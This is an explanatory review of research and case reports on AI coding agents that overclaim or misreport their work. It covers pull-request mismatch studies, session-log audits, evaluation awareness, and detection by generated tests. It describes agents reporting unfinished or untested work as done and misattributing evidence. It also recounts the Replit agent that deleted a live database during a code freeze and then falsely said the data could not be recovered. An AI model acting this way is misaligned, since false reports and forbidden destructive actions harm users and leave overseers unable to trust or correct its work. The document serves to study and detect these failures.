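Gains in honest reporting on a developer's own tests may not carry over to other tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure on impossible tasks, and the model improved clearly on OpenAI's tests. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete. Those reviews were possible to complete, so an honest report would have meant admitting to skipped work rather than to an impossible task.

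Cards for newer models are difficult to compare with these results. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OverclaimBench included no such instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category covers more than false reports, so false reports alone may have fallen by more or less than half.

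Outsiders can't always tell how a developer arrived at a figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that the Astra card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, was not encouraged that several specific misbehaviours had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to roughly zero in Astra. A model that had stopped only the behaviours its developer tests for would look as good on the card as one that had become more honest in general.

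### Whether the agents knew they were being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes a user depends on its work. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. Anthropic looks for such recognition using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

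Smyth and colleagues tried to make agents less likely to suspect a test by using neutral prompts and each company's ordinary software. If agents are more careful when they suspect a test, OverclaimBench understates how often they overclaim in normal use. It could also overstate the rate, because an agent that thinks the billing service is invented may see less reason to read all 100 files.

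## Observation of pull requests and recorded coding sessions

OverclaimBench and similar tests use tasks that researchers chose, so their results don't show how often agents misdescribe the work that developers actually give them. Records of ordinary work can help show this. GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, holds hundreds of thousands of pull requests written by agents, and some developers publish recordings of whole coding sessions. Researchers have searched both sources for false descriptions and reported headline rates from under 2% to over a third.

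### Mismatched pull requests

Gong and colleagues analysed 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents, all from fairly popular projects. They couldn't read them all, so they gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for how well its description fitted the changes:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The third checks whether the description's wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The 406 requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as strong mismatches.

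If each part is either fully right or fully wrong, a description that claims new tests when no test file changed scores 0.6 and narrowly counts as a mismatch, while one that fails only on scope or task type scores 0.7 and passes. A description that falsely says a login fault is fixed may still get a perfect score, because none of the three parts depends on what the program does.

Two of the researchers also labelled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and agreed closely (kappa 0.89). Judged by these labels, about three quarters of the requests the formula flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it flagged just over half of all the misaligned requests (recall 0.548). Partially aligned requests counted as aligned, which lowers the misalignment rate.

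These figures are consistent with a sample containing 42 misaligned requests, where the formula correctly flagged 23 and wrongly flagged eight others. It would then have missed 19 of the roughly 570 requests it left unflagged, or 3.3%. If the unflagged requests in the full set were similar, the true rate of clear mismatches would be about 4.6%. The true rate is probably lower than that, because the sample deliberately covered the whole range of scores and so contained more low-scoring requests than usual, but it is probably higher than 1.7%.

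Gong and colleagues classified what was wrong with the descriptions of 432 partially or wholly misaligned pull requests. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description claims a change that the agent did not make. The claimed change may be a feature, but it may also be a test or a correction to the documentation. Descriptions that left out significant changes made up 22.0%, and generic or unfinished text 18.8%.

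### Acceptance and delay

The rates varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Strong mismatch | Accepted, if mismatched | Accepted, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

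Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this difference comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests and had only eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%.

Copilot's figures may also reflect abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a request before doing the work and then stops, the request may describe changes that were never made. The description is still wrong, but a reviewer who sees an empty list of changes is unlikely to believe it.

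Mismatched requests took a mean of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for other requests. The delay was clear for Codex (38.6 hours against 5.7), but mismatched requests from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, only 14 in total, merged faster on average than those agents' other requests. A few extreme cases also seem to have raised the overall mean, since the breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 mismatched requests that merged, and these 112 average only about 34 hours.

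Mismatch remained associated with rejection and delay after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This doesn't show that the description caused the rejection, because a maintainer has good reason to reject a request that lacks the promised change, whatever the text says. Projects also reject requests for unrelated reasons. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 requests written with Claude Code and found that most rejections came from the project's circumstances, such as another solution being chosen or the request being too large.

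### Similarity in merged requests

A more reassuring analysis from January 2026, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using the same public collection as Gong and colleagues. It found that descriptions generally matched the code changes well, and slightly better for agents than for people. On a similarity score from CodeBERT, a model of text and code, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929. On a measure of shared vocabulary, agents averaged 0.12 and people 0.10.

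The two results are compatible, partly because Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests. Only about 0.6% of the merged requests in Gong's data were strong mismatches, because projects had rejected most of the strong mismatches.

As with generated comments, similarity is weak evidence that a description is true. It is hard to say whether a score of 0.936 is high without knowing how descriptions score when paired with the wrong changes. Gong and colleagues got the opposite impression from a similarity model of this general type. It flagged 60% of all requests as mismatched, but only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

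### Unfaithful claims in work reports

A recorded session contains much more evidence than a pull request because it includes the agent's transcript. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code.

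Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and chose one complete work report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or whose scope they could not settle, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim was "unfaithful" if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established, but a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

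At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points. The count may be too low, because claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute were not counted as unfaithful.

Unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports. Yang and colleagues' published scores for their automatic detector, FaithDetector, imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful. Reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if errors were independent, about 73% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share was about half that. Differences in report length explain some of the gap, since longer reports contain more claims that could be wrong.

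### How the reports were wrong

To study the errors, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They checked these admissions against the records, which matters because an agent may also agree with a mistaken user. They could classify 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

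| Category | Share of claims | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | How much the work covered or achieved |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A number, an action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The cause of a problem or how a tool behaves |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Which source, object or version the evidence concerned |

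The largest category has three subtypes. In the first, the agent claims that work is complete when a required part is missing. One agent merged changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result (uploaded it to a shared repository) and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

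In the second, the program doesn't work under a condition that the claim covers. An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page always explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect there.

In the third, the agent treats an intermediate step as proof of the final result. A user reported that database tables were missing, and an agent added code to create them before other parts of the program needed them, then said that this ensured the tables would exist. After a restart, the same errors appeared. The new code created no tables because it split the SQL (the commands that create the tables) into chunks and silently discarded any chunk that began with a comment, which was all of them.

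Misattributed evidence can be harder to spot, because the evidence is often genuine. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production server was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but it had tested the old version, which was still running. The new version had not started. Another agent said that its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

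Misreported observations include miscounts and misread checks. In one case, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported fourteen. In another, an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only the line giving the number of files examined, then announced "All clean". That line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found an error.

Most faulty explanations state a guess as fact. While trying to fix silent audio playback, an agent reported that one component was producing a stream without sound, but nothing it had observed showed that the fault lay in that component rather than another in the chain. An explanation like this can lead the next programmer to look in the wrong part of the code.

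In many of these cases the agent had done real work and passed tests, so asking only whether it had run something would not have revealed the problem. It is more useful to check whether the evidence applies to the right version, destination and conditions.

The percentages cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users are likely to notice a feature that fails on the first try and less likely to question a plausible explanation of why it failed. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

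### The cost of putting a report right

In 286 cases, Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the disputed report was delivered, including any repairs and missing work that the dispute led to.

| Measure | Mean | Median | Highest tenth of cases begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |

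A typical case therefore took less than six minutes, and a minority of long ones raised the mean. But these times include only the periods when the agent was responding or its tools were working. They exclude the time a user spent reading, thinking, trying the program or typing, so a case could have taken the user much longer.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. Excluding users' first challenges, which naturally express dissatisfaction, the figure was still 30.71%. Broken software probably accounts for some of this dissatisfaction, since a user whose program still crashes would be annoyed even by an accurate report.

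Multiplying these averages by the 37% of reports with unfaithful claims would not give a valid estimate of the total time lost, because the averages come only from errors that users challenged. An unnoticed error takes up no time in the session, though it may cause a good deal of trouble later, and some errors make no difference to anyone.

### Brevity and abandoned plans

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. It examines how much of an agent's work appears in its final report, and whether the report drifts toward the agent's original plan when the work departs from that plan.

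Their first measure is omission:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

On average, the reports left out 90.6% of the actions in the log, mentioning about one in eleven. A model that was given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log had an average F1 score of 0.202. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

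Both results mostly measure brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report of that length can cover no more than 4/59, or about 7%, of the log. Even "I updated all six files" would count as one action. A reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims would get an F1 score of 0.13. Neither score reflects whether the missing actions mattered, so the tests by Xu and colleagues are better evidence of harmful omissions.

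The second question bears on the theory that agents write false descriptions because they follow an outdated plan. To test it, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing gaps, and |P| is the number of steps in P. Then

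divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out the whole plan in order. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write to it and run the tests. It reads the file and writes to it twice, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

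Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further the work diverged from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair score. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this.

However, part of the pattern follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any reported steps that match the plan must match the log at least as well, so repair can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan. This is true even if the agent never looks back at the plan when writing the report. A useful control would be to swap in reports from other sessions and see how much of the correlation remains.

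The action types are also so broad that a report of editing one file matches a plan to edit another, and a high repair score doesn't show that any sentence is false. The theory of outdated plans predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for the theory.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but declined to draw conclusions from this number. A language model had judged the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%, for a kappa of 0.185. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, while they accepted 36%. They rejected "All tests pass", for example, because the agent had searched the test files in that session but never run them.

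Because the model was too lenient, they regard 35.3% as, if anything, a lower bound. It is close to Yang's 37.24% but does not confirm it, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of reports, and both come from the same collection of sessions.

### Errors that developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About 28% came from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had exported to public projects. The researchers counted an episode of "misalignment" only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. A model extracted candidate episodes and a second pass removed almost half of them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

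Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the complaint episodes, or about 3,640. These affected at most 18% of sessions, and fewer if some sessions had several. In one example, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

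Over time, the number of misalignment episodes per user message fell while the share involving inaccurate self-reports rose, so inaccurate self-reports may not have become more frequent per message. When Tang and colleagues examined code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise in share was not statistically significant in either. Inaccurate self-reports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in code editors. Command-line sessions also made up more of the later data, so the change in tools may explain some of the trend.

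Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of all misalignment episodes, and the agent needed prompting from the developer in 91.49% of those resolved. Their definition makes the second figure likely to be high, because corrections that an agent makes to its own mistakes before anyone objects seldom enter the data. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents almost never correct themselves.

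### Why 1.7% and 37% can both be right

Gong's rate for pull requests and Yang's rate for work reports differ by a factor of more than twenty. They answer different questions.

| | Gong and colleagues: 1.7% | Yang and colleagues: 37.24% |
|---|---|---|
| Text judged | Title and description of a pull request | Report to the user during a session |
| Threshold | Strong overall mismatch | One false or unsupported claim |
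| Evidence | Changed files, amount of code and task label | Conversation and tool records |
| Agents | Codex wrote 72% of the requests | Mostly Claude Code in the source collection |

Suppose an agent changes the login code and adds a test. It describes the pull request as "Fix login timeout and add a test", which fits the files and the size of the change. In its work report, the agent also claims that login now works on the production server, although it never deployed the fix. It would be reasonable for the pull request to pass Gong's formula and for the report to fail Yang's.

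The rates probably differ mainly because the studies set different thresholds for severity. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. Baumann and colleagues give the figure for SWE-chat alone as 1.8%. A strict definition can therefore produce a rate close to Gong's even in SWE-chat, where Yang and colleagues found 37%. The definitions also differ in scope, since Yang's includes miscounts and faulty explanations.

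Gong's formula cannot detect a false claim about behaviour if the right kinds of file changed, and even by its own standard it missed nearly half of the clear mismatches in the sample. But the rough correction above raises the rate from 1.7% to less than 5%, so missed mismatches are only a small part of the explanation.

The text of a pull request mainly describes changes that a reviewer can inspect. A work report may also make claims about tests, deployment and the causes of faults, which gives the agent more ways to be wrong. The mix of agents probably contributes less. Even the highest rate in Gong's data, Copilot's, was only 8.7%, and Claude Code's was below 1%.

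Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes. A study could do so by applying both rules to work reports and pull requests from the same jobs. SWE-chat links its sessions to the resulting code changes, so it could supply some of the material. Until then, neither number is a general error rate for what agents write about software. The lower number is more relevant to a maintainer who wants to know how often a description is obviously wrong, and the higher one to someone who intends to rely on every sentence of a report.

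### Causes and errors that leave no record

Recorded sessions often show that a claim was false without showing why the agent made it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48.17% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reports. The records rarely include much of the model's reasoning. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, only 11.5% of sessions contained any, usually in very short excerpts. Comparing agents doesn't identify the cause either, because people give different agents different jobs. Researchers need controlled experiments to do that.

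The records also don't show everything the agent did. In more than a third of the candidate episodes that Tang and colleagues rejected, the agent was accused of not doing something that it might have done outside the visible log. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 admitted claims because the records did not show the state of the work. They could not run the programs later, since a transcript doesn't preserve the servers, databases and settings of the time.

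A developer may likewise have tested a change without mentioning it in the pull request. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pairs of pull requests by agents and people to see whether changes came with suitable evidence of checking. Agents scored better, though Dautovi and Wu had expected them to do worse. The difference shrank considerably after they adjusted for linked issues, included tests and size. They conclude that a model judging such requests responds partly to how well they are presented. Their two human raters hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.154), so there was no reliable standard for correcting the model.

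The people in these collections are atypical because they work in public, and the SWE-chat developers also chose to have their sessions recorded. SWE-chat may be missing sessions that its developers abandoned. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with their ratings of session success, which average 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had ended in failure and gone unrecorded, the true average would be 58.6. False reports might be more common in the missing sessions, or rarer if the agent stopped before reporting anything.

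Finally, counts based on complaints miss errors that nobody noticed and errors that a developer fixed without telling the agent. Checking sampled reports against the logs, as Yang and colleagues did, finds some of these errors, but only where the log shows whether the report is true. If a developer never tries a game's promised online mode with a second player, the session can end without any sign that the mode doesn't exist.

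## Case reports of features that were described but did not exist

A case report starts with someone noticing that a description was wrong. It can describe the false claim, how someone discovered it, its consequences and what people changed afterwards. It can't show how common such errors are, because people tend to write about errors that are funny, expensive or embarrassing to a well-known company, and they can't write about errors they never discover. The samples of pull requests and work reports are much better evidence of frequency.

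A single case can still disprove a general claim, for example that nobody can know what a program does without reading its code.

### A team of raccoons

In August 2022, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for a product description of a game about raccoons that go on heists. GPT-3 wrote that "you and your team of thieving raccoons" would rob banks and steal priceless art, but no such game existed. Four years later, Willison gave Claude a screenshot of the description and a concept image, and told it to build the game without asking him about the design (Willison, 2026, *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*).

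In the finished game, one raccoon collects coins, fish and doughnuts in a yard while avoiding guards. Two other raccoons stand beside a dumpster as decoration. Willison played it and found "no team mechanics at all". Computer-controlled companions would have been enough to make a team, but the game doesn't have those either.

GPT-3's text was a specification for the game, and it became a false description when the game was made without the team. The request included the text, so missing context doesn't explain the omission.

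Claude's work report described a single masked raccoon and did not repeat the promise. It said the automated playthroughs had covered actions such as picking up loot, getting caught and moving on to the next night. Claude had built all of these features, but none of the listed checks tested teamwork, so they could all pass in a game without a team.

Willison changed neither the text nor the game. Two days later he gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (2026) describes the resulting game, which takes place in a museum. The player rescues two crewmates, and the raccoons stand on each other's backs to reach a golden sardine. GPT-3's text fits this game fairly well, so the requirement could be met. The second game had a different fault, a huge black sphere over each raccoon's head. The agent had missed it despite reviewing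 screenshots of its work.

### Multiplayer that someone tried

By October 2026, Willison had a strategy game with a real multiplayer mode. He says in *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026) that he has reviewed almost none of the code, which coding agents wrote over 321 commits (saved sets of changes) in a language he has hardly used. Several versions went by before he realised that the early ones relied on Phaser, a framework for 2D games.

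In the twelfth version, two phones within microphone range synchronize their games by exchanging sounds. A feature list could include this audio mode even if it didn't work. Willison's remark that the mode "induced headaches" is better evidence that it works, because it comes from using it.

An author can therefore know that a feature exists without reading the code. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026), Willison describes four games that he made without looking at the code and enjoyed playing. He also notes that models had long been able to make something that merely looked like a game, so screenshots would have been a poor substitute for playing.

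Playing a game gives good evidence only about what players can experience. Two players can tell within a minute whether they are in the same match, but they could play for weeks without learning whether a stranger can read their messages.

### Changing the program to fit the text

Soundslice turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In 2025, its error logs started to show uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary keyboard characters. The scanner had never supported this format. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025) says he was mystified for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it.

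The logs had recorded the failed uploads, but not why users expected them to work. Holovaty needed to see the false description as well.

Soundslice could not edit ChatGPT's false claim that its software imported tablature. The company considered putting disclaimers on its own site, but people would have seen them only after arriving with the wrong expectation. It decided instead to build a tablature importer, and changed the wording in its scanning system to announce the feature. Willison (2025) comments that this was easier than getting OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making the claim.

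Holovaty was happy to add a useful tool, although it was among the software he had least expected to write that year. He felt that the company had been forced to add it, and asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?"

He also speaks of meeting market demand, but the uploads are a poor measure of demand because ChatGPT had told people to make them. Some of those users might have been just as happy with any other program that plays tablature. A company that builds whatever a chatbot attributes to it sets its priorities based on the chatbot's mistakes, and then has to maintain what it builds. But these users had a real task, and the importer let them finish it. It would be hard to fault this decision, since the feature was feasible and could do little harm.

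OpenCage sells a geocoding service, which converts addresses into map coordinates and coordinates into addresses. ChatGPT recommended it for locating a mobile phone from its number alone, a feature it did not offer, and supplied Python code for doing so. According to The Decoder, OpenCage noticed that many new users tried the service briefly and then stopped. It contacted some of them, heard that the service wasn't working as they expected, and then reproduced the false recommendation in ChatGPT.

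In a statement quoted in *Don't believe ChatGPT*, OpenCage said it was not "technically capable" of offering phone lookup. OpenCage (2022) had already explained that finding a phone requires an app on the phone that has the user's permission to read its location. No change to OpenCage's program could make ChatGPT's claim true, so the company could only publish a denial.

That earlier explanation dates from April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and was written for people who already believed that OpenCage could find phones. ChatGPT may have repeated a human misconception from its training text. The claim about Soundslice could have arisen differently. For example, ChatGPT could have inferred the feature from what music software usually does. Neither company's account establishes why ChatGPT made the false claim.

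### A feature that an agent wrongly ruled out

A description can also deny a feature that exists. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs programs. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system.

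The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to his posts, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent said that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work for databases, and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin found that rollback did work. SFist (2025) reports that Replit later confirmed the recovery, which it called a restoration from backup, and attributed the agent's statement to "hallucination".

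The deletion caused the immediate damage, but if Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement and started again with an empty database, he would have permanently lost data that he could have recovered.

The product's documentation gave him some reason to doubt the agent. The Stack quoted a passage that listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback affects. But the passage was about the development environment, where programmers work on the software, and the agent had deleted data from the production database, which the live application used. He could not have been sure from the passage alone that his data was safe, and he found out by trying the rollback.

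When Lemkin pressed the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since the same agent had given a false account of the platform. Replit's word "hallucination" doesn't identify a cause either, because the agent may never have seen the documentation or may have failed to use it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, and the company also improved rollback. This separation should make a similar deletion less likely, but it wouldn't stop an agent from giving a user false information about what can be recovered.

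### False statements from the running program

A program can also output a false statement every time it runs. Roland Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, describes a feature of his website that notifies search engines when a page changes. It reported how many pages it had submitted, but this was the number of attempts, and the receiving service was rejecting all of them. Leth discovered this while looking for something else.

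Suppose, as a constructed example, that the site tries to submit 40 pages and the service rejects every one. Then

attempted = 40, accepted = 0

and the program displays "40 pages submitted". One repair is to change the wording to "Tried to submit 40 pages", which is true but gives the owner no hint of a problem. Another is to count acceptances, so that the program displays "0 pages submitted". This is also true, and it alerts the owner. But neither repair gets a single page accepted. For that, someone has to find out why the service is rejecting them.

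In the same week, Leth found that a control for clearing cached pages reported success even when he gave it page names that matched nothing. His notes for that quarter showed three features with the same defect, a pattern he had not noticed at the time.

Such errors can last a long time because a failed job looks like a successful one. Leth would probably have investigated the submission feature sooner if it had crashed. Tests may miss the problem if they check something else. In his food journal, a new safety check made one operation 22 times slower, but the tests kept passing because they checked whether results were correct, not how long they took. He learned of the slowdown only because one test had a time limit.

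Leth now defines "done" before the work begins, asks for evidence of the result, and looks at the result itself. He says this uses up most of the time AI had saved him, and that he still skims reports late in a session when everything seems to be going well.

### A missing permission check

False claims about security are especially hard to discover through ordinary use. If a server never checks permissions, authorized users can still do everything they expect to do. Someone has to try a forbidden action to find the missing check, and the first person to try may be an attacker.

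In January 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published a blog post by Nick Kuntz about running a Matrix server on its platform. Matrix is an encrypted chat system in which independently run servers exchange messages. The project's README called the server "production-grade", and a button let readers deploy their own copy. InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026) reports that Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, said the code did not yet implement any of the core features needed to exchange messages safely with other servers. It did not check permissions or uphold "power levels", which determine what each member of a chat room may do.

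About six hours after publication, Cloudflare added a correction to the post. The table compares the original claims with the faults InfoQ reported and with the later text. The later text comes from Kuntz's *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver* and from a copy of the repository, pfrwtf's *Matrix Homeserver on Cloudflare Workers*.

| Claim | Reported fault | Text after the correction |
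|---|---|---|
| The server is "production-grade" (README) | It lacks Matrix's core features | "not endorsed as ready for production" |
| It includes event authorization, which decides whether an action is allowed | No permission checks; a note in the code reads "TODO: Check authorization" | Claim remains |
| It includes state resolution, which settles conflicts between servers | Not implemented | Claim remains |
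| It supports Matrix's full system of end-to-end encryption | Verification appeared incomplete | Claim remains |

The correction described the project as a proof of concept and a personal project. Changing the text first was sensible because it takes minutes, much less time than writing the missing checks, and removes a reason to install an unsafe server. But a reader of the corrected post would still believe that the server controls who may do what.

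The corrected post is also incoherent about where the program came from. It names Synapse, a Matrix server written in Python, as the starting point, but later refers to lessons from porting Tuwunel, a different server. It describes the new code as TypeScript but shows samples in Rust. Anyone who knows the languages can spot the mismatch without running the program.

Specialists found the original errors by reading the post and the code. Jade Ellis, a Matrix developer, told The Stack that she first thought the project was a cool use case, but then read the post and found "quite overblown claims". The unfinished authorization work was marked in the code, so the evidence against the description was public from the start.

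It is less certain who wrote the false sentences. *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026) quotes Ellis's accusation that AI generated both the post and the README, and notes that the correction does not clarify how the author used AI. According to the later README, Claude Code helped with the implementation, but this doesn't establish that a model wrote the prose.

Hodgson was sympathetic to the author, pointing out that someone who uses a language model to build a prototype for an unfamiliar protocol might not know where to check for overstatement. People who know the subject can also miss errors. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the astrophysicist Paul Sutter presented a partly AI-written update to his own algorithm for finding empty regions between galaxies. Ten minutes in, a collaborator said that something seemed off, and the code turned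 out to mishandle the edges of the surveys. The known fault was in the code rather than in a generated description, but it also took a second person with the right knowledge to notice it.

Encryption would not have made up for the missing permission checks. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipients' devices can decrypt it. A server that cannot read the messages could still let someone without permission change a room's settings. Readers who correctly believe that the messages are encrypted may assume that the rest of the server is secure.

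A false claim that software has an export button wastes some of a user's time. If people trust a false claim about access control, they may put private conversations on the server, and a later correction can't undo the exposure if an intruder has already read them. InfoQ does not report an attack on anyone who used the Cloudflare project, but people who had already installed it could have acted on the correction only if they heard about it.

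## Trials of detection by running the program

Simon Willison learned by playing his raccoon game that it had no team. Researchers have tried to automate this kind of check by turning the claims in a description into tests and running them on the program. Kang and colleagues call this document testing. They tried it on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments whose accuracy they could judge clearly, and also used GPT-3.5 to write the tests.

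### From a comment to a test

The method has five steps.

1. A script collects the comment, the name and inputs of the Java method it describes, some information about the surrounding class, and a few example tests. It leaves out the method's code, because a model that sees the code may write tests to fit the code instead of the comment.
2. The model lists the testable statements in the comment, in the form "when [condition], then [behaviour]".
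3. For each statement, the model writes three tests with different inputs.
4. The script adds the tests to the project and discards those that don't compile, meaning that the computer can't turn them into a runnable program.
5. It runs the rest and counts passes and failures.

In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote in a comment that a method returned null, an empty value, if it did not recognise a column name. The model then wrote a test that looked up the column "UnknownCol" and expected null. The method threw an exception instead, so the test failed, and a developer could see exactly which statement in the comment was false.

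Step 4 keeps tests that fail on the current code, while some other test-writing methods discard them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that this can remove the tests that expose the code's defects.

### Reading the passes and failures

Kang and colleagues don't assume that every test is right, only that tests based on accurate comments pass more often. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability if it is inaccurate. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms turns this into a simple score:

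score = passes − w × failures

w = −log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] / log(p₁/p₂)

(The paper prints the second fraction upside down.) Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.7, and two thirds of comments are accurate. One pass raises the probability that a comment is accurate from 67% to 72%, while one failure lowers it to 40%. Here w is about 4.4, so a failure outweighs four passes. The calculation assumes that tests are independent, which is optimistic because three tests of the same misread statement will tend to fail together.

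In the experiment, the score worked best with w above 10. This makes sense because Kang and colleagues labeled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement, so an inaccurate comment could still pass most of its tests.

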